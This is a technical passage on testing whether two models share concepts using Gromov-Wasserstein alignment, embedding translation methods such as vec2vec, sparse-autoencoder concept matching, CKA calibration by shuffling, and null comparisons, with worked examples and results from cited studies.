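Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared this rate with an ordinary correlation, using judgements of colour similarity rather than activations. In total, 426 participants with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated pairs drawn from 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers averaged the ratings within each group. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, describing each colour by its hex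 code, a six-character code used in web design, and averaged five rounds of answers. Both OpenAI models are now several generations old.

They also included two simple colour models as a baseline. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, and LAB comes with a standard formula for how different two colours look. Neither is learned from text, so a score that they can reach is weak evidence of what a language model has learned.

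For each comparison, Kawakita and colleagues ran the Gromov-Wasserstein solver 500 times, each time with a different regularisation strength and a random starting coupling. They kept the coupling with the lowest cost, not counting the entropy term, and only then scored it against the colour labels.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
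| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random pairing would match one colour in 93 on average, or 1.08 per cent. GPT-4 and LAB had similar correlations with the human judgements, but the solver paired 85 colours correctly for GPT-4 and four for LAB. GPT-3.5 had a lower correlation than LAB but a higher matching rate. The correlation between GPT-4 and the colour-blind participants was 0.67, but the matching rate was exactly at chance.

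The two scores come apart because the correlation takes the true pairing as given. If both distance tables are standardised to mean zero and variance one, and $r$ is the ordinary correlation between them, the average squared difference under the true pairing is

$$2(1 - r)$$

A correlation amounts to the cost of one coupling, the true one, so it doesn't show whether another coupling would fit better. A high correlation can come from broad agreement, for example that reds are far from greens, even when the order within the reds differs completely. Kawakita and colleagues cite earlier work in which the correlation was 0.95 but there was no item-level match at all.

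The Gromov-Wasserstein cost is the value at the minimum and doesn't show which pairing produces it. A high matching rate shows that the minimum is at or near the true pairing, which is the second step of the inference. The matching rate also has a known chance level, which the cost lacks.

The matching rate can be too strict because it counts all wrong matches equally, while for interventions the size of the errors also matters. When the coupling paired a GPT-3.5 colour with the wrong one, the two were usually similar, so a Procrustes map based on that coupling might still be roughly right. For LAB, the wrong matches weren't close to the true colours.

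A low rate is also ambiguous, since the solver may have missed the best coupling even after 500 runs. Anyone with the labels can check this by computing the cost of the true pairing. The search failed if that cost is lower than the one the solver reached, whereas a higher cost means that a wrong pairing fits the geometry better than the true one.

The main practical limitation is the need for labels, because a researcher has to check each match against the true partner. If only some of the items in a cloud are labelled, the researcher can compute the rate of correct matches only on those items and hope that the rest behave similarly.

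The result is strong evidence that GPT-4's answers about colour have the same fine structure as human answers. Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the model's internal representations share this structure, because they could not obtain GPT-4's embeddings. They also note that the participants spoke English and that most of the training text was presumably in English, which may have helped the alignment.

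### Translation without pairs

There is a serious case that geometry alone is often enough to pair the right items. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's couplings translated most words between English and the Romance languages without a dictionary, and *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) cites a line of such work in which a rotation found without any translated pairs was enough to translate words. The same paper argues that if several media depict one world, and training relates the same states of that world, the resulting representations coincide up to a rotation, though pairing items would still require finding that rotation.

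Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a translation between text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector, usually for search. Their method, vec2vec, trains a small network to translate one model's vectors into the other's, using a million passages for each model with no passage in common. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, which pushes the translations towards the target model's distribution. Training also penalises vectors that change when translated to the other model and back, and translated vectors whose pairwise relations don't fit the target space.

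Jha and colleagues tested the translator on new passages by checking how often the true counterpart was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector. This matching rate, which evaluates a map instead of a coupling, ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 across 20 translations among five models.

Six of the 20 are weak evidence because they connect models built on the same underlying network, BERT, and using the vectors unchanged already gave a rate of 0.99 or 1.00. The other 14 connect models with different underlying networks. The unchanged vectors scored 0.00 there, so vec2vec's scores of 0.82 to 1.00 are impressive.

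Gromov-Wasserstein also scored 0.00 on those 14. Jha and colleagues gave it an advantage by putting the same passages in both clouds, and they tried several settings with and without entropic regularisation. On average, the couplings ranked the correct passage between 2,664th and 3,888th, compared with about 4,096th for guessing. They contained a little coarse information but almost nothing about individual passages.

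Those failures also show that average similarity can be misleading. When vec2vec translated vectors from the model Granite to the model GTE, the translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to their true counterparts, and 95 per cent were closest to the right one. The Gromov-Wasserstein coupling's translations had an average similarity of 0.85, but none were closest to the right one. These translations were weighted averages of candidate vectors, which probably lie near the centre of all the vectors and are therefore fairly close to every one of them.

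Since vec2vec succeeded on the same models, their geometry must contain enough information to identify passages. The Gromov-Wasserstein solver may have missed the best coupling, or 8,192 points may have been too few. The second explanation is plausible because vec2vec also needs a lot of data. When Jha and colleagues trained it to translate from GTE to a model called GTR, the rate was 0.01 with 10,000 GTE vectors and 0.81 with 50,000.

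The method also depends on its random start and on several parts of its training. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators from different random starts for a fixed number of passes through the data. A matching rate of 80 per cent was reached by 14 of the 15 between related models and by three of the 15 between unrelated ones. They report the best of several starts, but someone with no known pairs could not calculate a matching rate to identify the good run. Removing any one of the round-trip penalty, the penalty on pairwise relations or the adversarial network on the shared internal space cut the GTE-to-GTR rate from 0.91 to zero.

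Success also depended on the data and the models. On medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training passages, rates between unrelated models ranged from 0.01 to 0.60. Translations into CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, scored at most 0.35, and translations out of CLIP ranged from 0.00 to 0.72. Jha and colleagues propose their hypothesis only for models with the same objective and medium.

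Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced this training with a simpler procedure that is close in spirit to Gromov-Wasserstein. It groups each model's vectors into clusters and matches the cluster centres, using only the cosine similarities $S^A$ and $S^B$ among the centres within each model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one matches. Reordering a table doesn't change the sum of its squared entries, so maximising the sum above is the same as minimising the total squared difference between the tables. This is the Gromov-Wasserstein problem with similarities in place of distances, restricted to one-to-one matches between a few cluster centres.

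The matched centres then serve as landmarks. Dar describes each passage by its similarity to every landmark and pairs it with the average of the passages in the other model that have the most similar descriptions. Dar then fits a Procrustes map to these rough pairs and improves it by repeating the matching and fitting. Matching the centres only once was unreliable, so Dar runs the matching from 30 starting points, keeps the best result, and combines the results from several clusterings.

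Dar reports that this method equals or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with about 60,000 vectors instead of two million, on an ordinary processor. The final map is linear and almost a rotation, which suggests that vec2vec used an elaborate network for a simple problem. This result may also explain part of the earlier failure, because cluster centres average out the quirks of individual passages and are few enough to search thoroughly. Both methods assume that the two sets of passages come from the same distribution.

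Matching images to text is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried it in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, with 33 vision models and 27 language models on four datasets. For each category, such as "cat" or "airplane", they averaged a vision model's vectors for pictures of it and, separately, a language model's vectors for descriptions of it. They then tried to match the two sets of averages using only the similarities within each set. Gromov-Wasserstein was one of the objectives they considered, alongside versions of CKA and mutual nearest neighbours.

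The matches were better than chance for many sets of categories, but accuracy varied greatly with the choice of categories. Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to pick subsets for which a good match was likely. Their results show that blind matching is possible for favourable concepts, but not that it would work for whichever concept a researcher wants to steer. Finding the best match is also hard, and they report that even a leading commercial solver fails to do so with fewer than 30 categories.

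In a separate check, they started from the true pairing and shuffled more and more of it. Average similarity fell steadily, but it also fell for randomly initialised networks, so the drop alone doesn't show that training gave the two models the same concepts.

### Matching whole distributions

Some unpaired methods dispense with a coupling and only require that translated activations, taken together, look like the other model's activations. Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tested whether this recovers the right pairs. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each model. Write $E_A$ for the part that turns an activation of model A into a code, the list of how strongly each dictionary direction is present, and $D_A$ for the part that turns a code back into an activation. With $a$ and $b$ the two models' activations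 for the same input, they distinguish four properties:

- **Translation for each input:** A's code, decoded with B's dictionary, gives B's activation, so $D_B(E_A(a)) = b$.
- **Concept consistency for each input:** both models give the input the same code, so $E_A(a) = E_B(b)$.
- **Translation in distribution:** the translated activations $D_B(E_A(a))$, taken over all inputs, have the same distribution as B's activations.
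- **Concept consistency in distribution:** the codes from A and from B have the same distribution.

If a property holds for each input, it also holds in distribution, but the converse is false for the same reason as in the triangle example. A translator that turns every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat still produces exactly the right set of points. Matching distributions is a weaker requirement than a Gromov-Wasserstein cost of zero, because the translator may also stretch or scramble distances as long as the overall distribution matches.

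Dhimoila and colleagues used 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and three vision models: ViT, trained to classify images; DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and SigLIP, trained to match images with captions. The translation score combines a measure of how well translated activations reproduce the real ones with tests of whether probes and deletions carry over. In one such test, they removed the dictionary entries linked to ten image classes and checked whether a classifier stopped recognizing those ten but still recognized the rest. The consistency score repeats the probe and deletion tests on the codes themselves. For both scores, 1 is roughly a perfect result.

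| Training, in addition to reconstructing each model's own activations | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| both properties in distribution, no pairs | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| round trips to the other model and back, no pairs | 0.072 | 0.000 |
| translation, all images paired | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| concept consistency, all images paired | 0.055 | 0.602 |
| translation and concept consistency, all images paired | 0.733 | 0.619 |
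| both properties in distribution, plus both for 1 pair in 1,000 | 0.738 | 0.795 |

Unpaired training did no better than training the autoencoders separately. The deletion scores are zero partly because Dhimoila and colleagues set them to zero when the probe transfers too poorly, but the translation score of 0.012 is also a clear failure.

That failure isn't direct evidence against Gromov-Wasserstein. The distributional loss, a sliced maximum mean discrepancy, projects both clouds onto many single directions and compares the projections. Unlike Gromov-Wasserstein, it doesn't compare distances within one model with distances within the other. The unpaired runs also lacked the penalty on pairwise relations that vec2vec needed. The experiment does show that similar distributions are no evidence of a correct pairing.

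The unpaired training worked on artificial data. Dhimoila and colleagues generated inputs by switching on a few concepts at random, adding noise and passing the result through random layers. Matching the distributions of the codes gave 0.98 for translation and 0.99 for consistency. They think the artificial data were too simple to leave much ambiguity. Success on such data is therefore a poor reason to trust a method on real models.

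In the paired results, translation scores 0.728 but concept consistency scores 0.217 (see table). In theory, the two are equivalent if the autoencoders reconstruct perfectly and no two codes decode to the same activation. The second condition can fail because a sparse autoencoder has more dictionary directions than the activation has dimensions. For example, model A might represent "striped" with entry 12 and model B with entry 90, while B's dictionary has the same direction in both entries. Translation would then work even though the codes disagree, which fits the scores. In such a case, an intervention that moves a whole activation may transfer, but one that switches off entry 12 in both models would not.

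### Why a round trip is a poor check

A tempting way to check an unpaired map is to translate an activation into the other model and back, and see whether it returns to where it started. This property is called cycle consistency. In the triangle, swapping cat and dog twice brings both back, so the wrong map passes perfectly. The same holds for any invertible distortion $R$ that slips into the outward map $RQ$, because the return map can undo it:

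$$(RQ)^{-1}(RQ)\,a = a$$

Dhimoila and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the activations survived the round trip. Separately trained autoencoders scored 0.561, although their average alignment score was 0.009. Training on paired translation raised alignment to 0.473 but lowered the round-trip score to 0.121. A high round-trip score therefore doesn't show that a map pairs the right items, though a round-trip penalty can help train one. In vec2vec, that penalty was necessary, but only in combination with the other penalties.

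### The value of a few known pairs

Known pairs rule out alternative pairings that distances or distributions cannot. Dhimoila and colleagues gave the autoencoders one true pair per 1,000 images, about 1,200 in all, and both scores matched or exceeded those from full pairing (last row of the table). Their appendix gives the translation score as 0.732 instead of 0.738, which does not change the conclusion.

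Consistency was higher with 1,200 pairs than with 1.2 million, but this doesn't show that fewer pairs are better, because the run with 1,200 pairs also matched distributions and the fully paired run in the table did not. The same pattern appeared between the image and text halves of CLIP-type models, where unpaired training scored 0.000 on both measures, full pairing scored 0.277 and 0.345, and using one pair in 1,000 scored 0.505 and 0.554. The tables have no run with the 1,200 pairs alone, so they don't show how much the unpaired images contributed. The 1,200 pairs are enough to fit an ordinary Procrustes map, since these vision models have 768 dimensions.

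Which pairs are known matters as well as how many, because a known pair rules out a symmetry only if the symmetry moves that item. In the triangle with sides 1, 3 and 3, knowing that car goes with car does not help, because the swap leaves car in place, but knowing that cat goes with cat rules out the swap, which fixes the whole matching. To transfer a sentiment vector, a researcher would want pairs of clearly positive and clearly negative reviews, since a hundred neutral pairs might not determine the vector's sign.

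A researcher who can run both language models can easily get such pairs by passing the same reviews through each, so the blind search is unnecessary. Researchers need unpaired methods when the inputs are unavailable, as with a database that holds only vectors from an unknown model, or when the two systems take different kinds of input that nobody has matched.

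## How unrelated models can score as similar

In model A, cat and dog are 1 apart and car is 3 from each. If model B's words are instead rose, tulip and hammer, with rose and tulip 1 apart and hammer 3 from each, the two distance tables are still identical, so the Gromov-Wasserstein cost is still 0. The best couplings match car with hammer and the animals with the flowers. The resulting Procrustes map turns a vector that moves animals towards vehicles into one that moves flowers towards tools. The matching rate cannot be used to detect this, because cat has no true partner in B.

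A low cost therefore supports the third step of the inference only if clouds without shared concepts would usually have a higher cost. Unrelated clouds of 1,000 reviews are very unlikely to look similar by chance, because 499,500 pairwise distances would have to match, compared with three for a triangle. But large clouds can still have similar distances for systematic reasons that have little to do with concepts. The simplest is that they spread out by similar amounts along their main directions.

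### Clouds with the same spread

Suppose each model's activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so that they form an ellipsoidal cloud. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix point along the ellipsoid's axes, and the eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. The list of eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, is the cloud's spectrum. Two Gaussian clouds with the same spectrum are rotations of each other, so any cost that compares only distances within each cloud is zero between them.

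For clouds with different spectra, the calculation is easiest with inner products in place of distances. Let $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ be two matched pairs drawn independently from the coupling. The cost is

$$\min_{\Gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(x^{\top}x' - y^{\top}y'\big)^2\Big]$$

Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_A^2) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B^2) - 2\,\lVert \Sigma_{AB} \rVert_F^2, \qquad \Sigma_{AB} = \mathbb{E}[x y^{\top}]$$

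where $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the two covariance matrices. The coupling affects only the last term, so the best coupling is the one with the largest cross-covariance $\Sigma_{AB}$. Write $\lambda_k$ and $\mu_k$ for the sorted eigenvalues of A and B. The joint covariance matrix of $x$ and $y$ cannot have negative eigenvalues, which limits $\lVert \Sigma_{AB} \rVert_F^2$ to at most $\sum_k \lambda_k \mu_k$. A coupling reaches this limit if it builds both clouds from the same standard Gaussian numbers $z_k$, with $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,z_k$ as the coordinate along A's $k$-th axis and $\sqrt{\mu_k}\,z_k$ along B's. The minimum cost is then

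$$\sum_k \lambda_k^2 + \sum_k \mu_k^2 - 2\sum_k \lambda_k\mu_k = \sum_k (\lambda_k - \mu_k)^2$$

Suppose model A's activations have variance 4 along a sentiment direction and variance 1 along a formality direction. Model B has the same variances, but its directions are text length and British versus American spelling. The cost between A and B is 0, and the best coupling can pair A's most positive texts with B's longest ones. Model C has sentiment and formality directions like A's, with variances of 3 and 2, so its cost to A is $(4-3)^2 + (1-2)^2 = 2$. By this measure, B is more similar to A than C is, even though only C shares A's features.

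The coupling also leaves every sign open, as with the mirror-image reviews, because replacing $z_k$ by $-z_k$ in one cloud doesn't change the cost.

*Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* gives the same formula and notes that different covariance matrices with equal spectra are at distance zero. It credits the formula to Salmona, Delon and Desolneux (2021), whose *Gromov-Wasserstein Distances between Gaussian Distributions* mainly studies the harder problem with squared Euclidean distances. In that problem, the coupling also affects the covariances between squared coordinates, so fourth-order moments matter as well as variances. Salmona and colleagues solved it exactly only for Gaussian couplings, and otherwise gave upper and lower bounds. *Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein between Gaussian Distributions* (2021) notes that it was not known whether the best coupling must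 be Gaussian. Salmona and colleagues' lower bound depends only on the two spectra, and is about 9.1 for (4, 1) and (3, 2). This value is not comparable to the inner-product cost of 2, because it bounds a cost based on squared distances, but both are zero when the spectra are equal.

### What non-Gaussian structure adds

Real activations aren't Gaussian, but the expansion above and the limit on the cross-covariance hold for any two clouds with mean zero. So the sum of squared eigenvalue differences is a lower bound on the inner-product cost of real clouds. *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* proves a version of this bound that also covers clouds with nonzero means. The cost always equals the bound for Gaussian clouds but may exceed it for others.

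For example, suppose A's activations are single numbers, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and B's follow a standard Gaussian. Both have variance 1, so the floor is 0. The best coupling pairs B's positive values with +1 and its negative values with −1. Its cross-covariance is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, and its cost is $2 - 4/\pi$, about 0.73. All of this cost comes from the difference in shape between A's two-point distribution and B's continuous one.

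A low cost can therefore reveal shared clumps, skew and outliers, which the spectrum doesn't capture. Skew can also determine which direction along an axis in one model matches which direction in the other. If most reviews are mildly positive and a few are furious, both models may have a long tail on the negative side, and a coupling that reverses the axis then has a higher cost than one that doesn't. A researcher can compute the lower bound on the cost from two lists of eigenvalues and check how much higher the full cost is. When both are close to zero, the point clouds agree in more than their variances. Such agreement is less likely to occur by accident, although it does in the example of the flowers and the hammer.

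An experiment in *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* compared BERT with 23 smaller models trained to imitate it, using 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news texts. It fitted a Gaussian to each model's embeddings and compared the resulting costs with CKA, which uses the true pairing of embeddings by text. The correlation was −0.50 on the reviews and −0.20 on the news texts, and the second was not statistically significant ($p = 0.365$). Even among imitations of one model, similar means and covariances were a weak guide to whether two models arranged individual texts alike.

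In the other experiment, the spectrum depended heavily on what the texts were about. Each of 120 artificial users posted 400 texts about science, news or entertainment. One of two embedding models, chosen at random for each user, processed that user's posts. The models had 384 and 768 dimensions. Grouping the users by their spectra alone nearly recovered the three topics, even though the data came from both models. Two models can therefore score as similar when they process the same texts, because the texts vary by similar amounts in similar numbers of ways, and the calculation ignores the directions of that variation.

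### Generic sources of similarity in real models

A few dominant directions can determine most of the Gromov-Wasserstein cost. Suppose a researcher rescales each model's cloud so that its variances add up to 1, and a single direction has 0.9 of the total in both. The Gaussian floor is then at most 0.01, however the other directions differ. It would be about 0.81 between one of these clouds and a cloud that spreads evenly over many directions. Sentiment might vary entirely within the remaining tenth of the variance, where a complete mismatch hardly affects the score. Paired measures have a related weakness. If the dominant direction in both models orders the texts by length in exactly the same way, linear CKA is at least 0.98 even when nothing else in the models matches. The Gromov-Wasserstein cost can be low even if the two directions order the texts differently.

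Clustering can give two models the same geometry even when their categories are unrelated. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) cites work on neural collapse, in which the categories of a classification network end up at the corners of a regular simplex at its final layer. A regular simplex is an equilateral triangle extended to more dimensions, so every corner is equally far from every other. If one network distinguishes ten dog breeds, another distinguishes ten kinds of truck, and both have collapsed completely, then all 3,628,800 ways of pairing breeds with trucks match the networks' category averages at zero cost after normalisation. The paper also cites work that finds an analogous structure in language models.

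**High dimension** makes the distances between random points nearly equal. Among 1,000 random points in 2,048 dimensions, with independent coordinates of equal variance, distances vary by only about 1.6 per cent around their mean. If a researcher draws two such clouds and divides each distance table by its mean, a random one-to-one matching of their points has a Gromov-Wasserstein cost of about 0.0005, which could look like a near-perfect fit. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which weakens the effect, but a raw cost still needs a reference point.

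**Shared inputs** can make two models' clouds similar in shape. Two language models that process the same review receive the same words in the same order, even if they split them into different tokens. If researchers take the activation at the last token, and both models separate exclamation marks from full stops, the two clouds will have matching clumps whether or not either model represents sentiment. Word frequency could have a similar effect on clouds of single words. If both models place rare words far from common ones, part of the distance table reflects how often words occur, which two languages or two unrelated subjects may have in common. Properties of the inputs can produce much of the similarity. The LAB colour formula, for example, involves no learning from text but still had a correlation of 0.71 with human judgements.

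Hu and colleagues tested how far shared words explain the similarity between language models. They inserted about 300 words into six prompts that asked the model to think about, for example, a word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They then pooled the words from all the prompts and shuffled them across positions, which kept the words but destroyed the meaning. The models were much more alike on the real prompts than on the scrambled ones, and the gap widened in later layers. The real prompts also gave higher alignment than comparisons with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word vectors based on which words occur together.

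This is good evidence that shared words and positions don't account for all of the similarity. It probably overstates how much the rest depends on meaning, because such nonsense was rare in the models' training data and the models may have processed it less consistently.

### Many dimensions and few samples

Paired measures have a further problem when a cloud has many dimensions and few points. Gröger and colleagues consider two clouds of $n$ points with $d_A$ and $d_B$ independent coordinates of variance 1, and no relationship between the clouds. The true cross-covariance is zero, but its estimate from the sample is not:

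$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\Sigma_{AB} \rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_A d_B}{n-1}$$

Each entry of the estimate contains a little sampling noise. Squaring the entries makes the noise positive, so it adds up across the millions of entries in a wide model instead of cancelling. If two models share nothing and both clouds have $d$ dimensions, linear CKA comes out at roughly $d/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of reviews. With 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.67 for 1,000 reviews and 0.02 for 100,000.

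The inflation also occurs when the models have some real similarity. In a construction by Gröger and colleagues, the true CKA is fixed below 1, but the CKA computed from a fixed number of samples approaches 1 as the models get wider.

Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids most of this. If two clouds are unrelated, each list of $k$ neighbours is a random selection from the other $n - 1$ points, and the expected overlap is

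$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

whatever the width. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, chance is about 0.01. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models is about sixteen times that baseline.

Searching over layers inflates scores too. Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest result. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 such pairs, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models have more. Since larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, their scores could rise with size even if their representations become no more alike.

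### Calibrating scores by shuffling

A null comparison supplies the missing reference point. Gröger and colleagues build one by shuffling. They keep the first model's activations in order, randomly reorder the rows of the second model's, and compute the score again. Each cloud keeps its width, spectrum and clusters, but row 17 no longer refers to the same input in both models. After 200 or more shuffles, they take the 95th percentile of all the scores, including the real one, as a threshold $\tau$. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

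$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.67 is rescaled to 0.24. When the reported number is the highest score over all layer pairs, the calibration applies the same shuffle to every layer and takes the highest score again each time, so that the search raises the null scores as much as the real one.

They then repeated the test behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, using 1,024 images and captions and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity rose with the language model's capability.

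| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 combinations) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA already corrects for sampling noise, yet its raw scores still rose with capability. That trend disappeared only after calibration, so the layer search is the likely cause. Linear CKA and Procrustes still showed a weaker trend after calibration, consistent with Gröger and colleagues' description that the trend in global measures "largely disappears". Calibration barely weakened the evidence that better models agree more about which inputs are neighbours.

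After calibration, all 204 combinations were still significantly more similar than chance on both global and local measures. Calibration removed most of the evidence that global similarity grows with capability, but it didn't show that global similarity was absent.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on how close neighbours are, using a version of CKA in which only very near points count. Its raw scores were close to 1, but after calibration they fell to about zero, and most were indistinguishable from chance. Vision and language models agreed on which points were neighbours but not on the exact distances between them. This is a problem for the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, which compares distances rather than lists of neighbours.

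Two language models may have more in common than a language model and a vision model. Hu and colleagues compared 23 language models using unbiased CKA and the same shuffling procedure. At matching relative depths, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most of the pairs they show, with a modest drop near the final layers. Ordinary CKA would have been nearly useless here because they compared only about 100 items at a time. With that many items and 4,000 equally varied dimensions, the formula above gives 0.98 for unrelated models.

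### What shuffling leaves unexplained

Shuffling tests whether the two models' rows are related in any way. If both models order reviews by length and agree on nothing else, the real score is high and the shuffled scores are low, so the calibrated score is also high. The calibration removes the effects of width and layer search, but agreement about length, punctuation or word frequency still raises the calibrated score.

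Untrained networks can score as similar, sometimes because both preserve the geometry of their inputs. When Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through pairs of networks with unrelated random weights, raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But calibrated CKA can't be zero for every pair of untrained networks. A random linear map with many more outputs than inputs nearly preserves distances, so two such maps place the same inputs close together, and shuffling the pairs destroys this match. Schnaus and colleagues observed something like this when they broke up the true pairs, since similarity fell for randomly initialised networks too. In Murphy and Brostow's study, a control with re-initialised layers still reached a CKA of 0.57, against 0.78 in the main comparison.

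### Why shuffling cannot calibrate the Gromov-Wasserstein cost

For the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, shuffling doesn't even provide a baseline. Suppose a shuffle moves B's point $j$ to row $\pi(j)$. For any coupling $\Gamma$ of the original clouds, define a new one by moving its columns in the same way:

$$\Gamma'_{i\,\pi(j)} = \Gamma_{ij}$$

The new coupling matches the same points, so it has the same cost. Every coupling of the original clouds has a counterpart with the same cost after the shuffle, and vice versa, so the lowest cost can't change. In the triangle, listing B's words in the order hammer, rose, tulip leaves the six matches and their costs unchanged.

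After 200 shuffles, the researcher has 201 identical costs. The threshold equals the real cost and the $p$-value is 1, even if A and B are copies of the same model. In practice the costs may differ a little, because the solver can stop at different local minima. That spread measures the solver's reliability, so using it as the null distribution would be a mistake.

Shuffling does work for quantities that depend on the pairing. A researcher can compare the cost of the true pairing with the costs of random pairings. The matching rate needs no simulation, since its chance level is known. Shuffling the known pairs also changes the fused version of the cost, because its penalty refers to particular rows. All of these options require known pairs.

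### Null comparisons that work without pairs

A researcher can also replace B's cloud instead of reordering its rows. This means generating many null clouds that keep some generic property of B's cloud but lack the shared concepts, and computing the cost between A and each one. If the real cost is lower than each of 99 null costs, the $p$-value is 0.01. Every run has to use the same number of points, normalisation, regularisation and number of restarts, because each of these affects the cost. A researcher who reports the lowest cost over all layer pairs also has to repeat that search for every null cloud.

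| Null cloud | A lower real cost rules out | What could still explain the low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian cloud with B's spectrum | dominant directions, width and sample size as the whole explanation | clusters or skew with unrelated meanings |
| B's activations for different concepts | a shape that B gives to any set of texts | differences in length, vocabulary or variety between the two sets |
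| Untrained copy of B, same inputs | architecture and input geometry | dominant directions and clusters that any training produces |
| B's design trained on scrambled data | word frequency and general effects of training | shared concepts other than the one of interest |

The spectrum-matched cloud is the easiest null to build. The researcher computes the eigenvalues of B's covariance matrix and draws $n$ random points with those variances, without further access to B. This null would reveal the false match with the model that had length and spelling in place of sentiment and formality, because random clouds with a spectrum of (4, 1) would fit A just as well. It would not reveal the false match between the collapsed dog and truck classifiers. Ten equidistant clusters fit another ten equidistant clusters much better than they fit a smooth ellipsoid, so the real cost would be lower than the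 null cost even though the categories have nothing in common.

A null comparison between clouds of different concepts tests for that case directly. The flowers and the hammer serve as the null for the animals and the car. Both comparisons cost zero, so the matching triangle is no evidence of shared concepts. For sentiment, A's cloud could contain 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews. The real comparison would use the same reviews in B, and the null would use 500 recipes and 500 weather reports in B. If the null cost is equally low, two clumps of equal size are enough to explain the match. A higher null cost might only mean that recipes are more varied than reviews, since the experiment with artificial users showed that topics differ in their spectra. Matching the sets for length, vocabulary and total variance reduces this problem, and several different null sets are better than one.

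An untrained copy of B gets the same reviews as A but has random weights. Its activations still reflect tokens, positions and whatever geometry the inputs already have. It is often too weak a null, because training of almost any kind may create dominant directions and clusters that random weights lack. If the trained B scores as more similar to A than the untrained copy does, that shows training made the point clouds more alike, but not what the models learned.

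A model trained on scrambled data provides a stricter null. A researcher could shuffle the words within each training document and train B's architecture on the result from scratch. The model would go through the same optimisation process and learn which words are common, but it could not learn anything that depends on word order. It might still learn that "excellent" and "delightful" occur in the same documents, so a sentiment direction could survive the scrambling, and the null would then be too strict for sentiment. Shuffling words across documents as well would remove that information and leave little besides word frequency. Parra's protein-sequence models are a similar control because they are trained, but on irrelevant data.

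The obstacle is compute, since each null model requires a full training run and more than one is needed to estimate how much the null Gromov-Wasserstein cost varies. Scrambling only the inputs, as Hu and colleagues did, takes almost no compute, but the model processing them still has everything it learned from ordinary text.

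## Whether similar geometry means the same features

Suppose a low Gromov-Wasserstein cost has passed every test so far: the coupling pairs each review with itself, and no null cloud has a cost close to the real one. Models A and B then arrange the reviews in much the same way. The fourth step of the inference is to conclude that they have the same features, which can mean at least three things.

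Two models share information about a property if some classifier, however complicated, can predict the property from each model's activations. They share directions if both represent the property as a direction and the map aligning their activation clouds carries A's direction onto B's. They share a dictionary if one list of features describes both models and largely the same features are active in both when they process the same text.

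Two models can share information without sharing a direction. Suppose each text quotes two critics, who either agree or disagree. Model A represents agreement as a direction. Model B has one coordinate per critic, +1 for a positive verdict and −1 for a negative one. The product of the coordinates is +1 when the critics agree and −1 when they disagree, so a small neural network could read agreement from B perfectly. But the texts in which the critics agree lie at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the others lie at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both groups average to $(0,0)$, so the difference between their means is zero. No single vector added to B's representations turns disagreement into agreement in every text.

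Shared directions don't guarantee a shared dictionary either. Dhimoila and colleagues' autoencoders could translate activations well even though their codes disagreed. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of one model. They compare entries by direction and by activation similarity, which is the cosine between the lists of how strongly each entry is active on every input. Either similarity can be 1 while the other is 0. For example, if both dictionaries have one entry for praise of films and another for praise of restaurants, all four entries could have the same direction, yet one dictionary's film entry would never be active on the same input as the other's restaurant entry.

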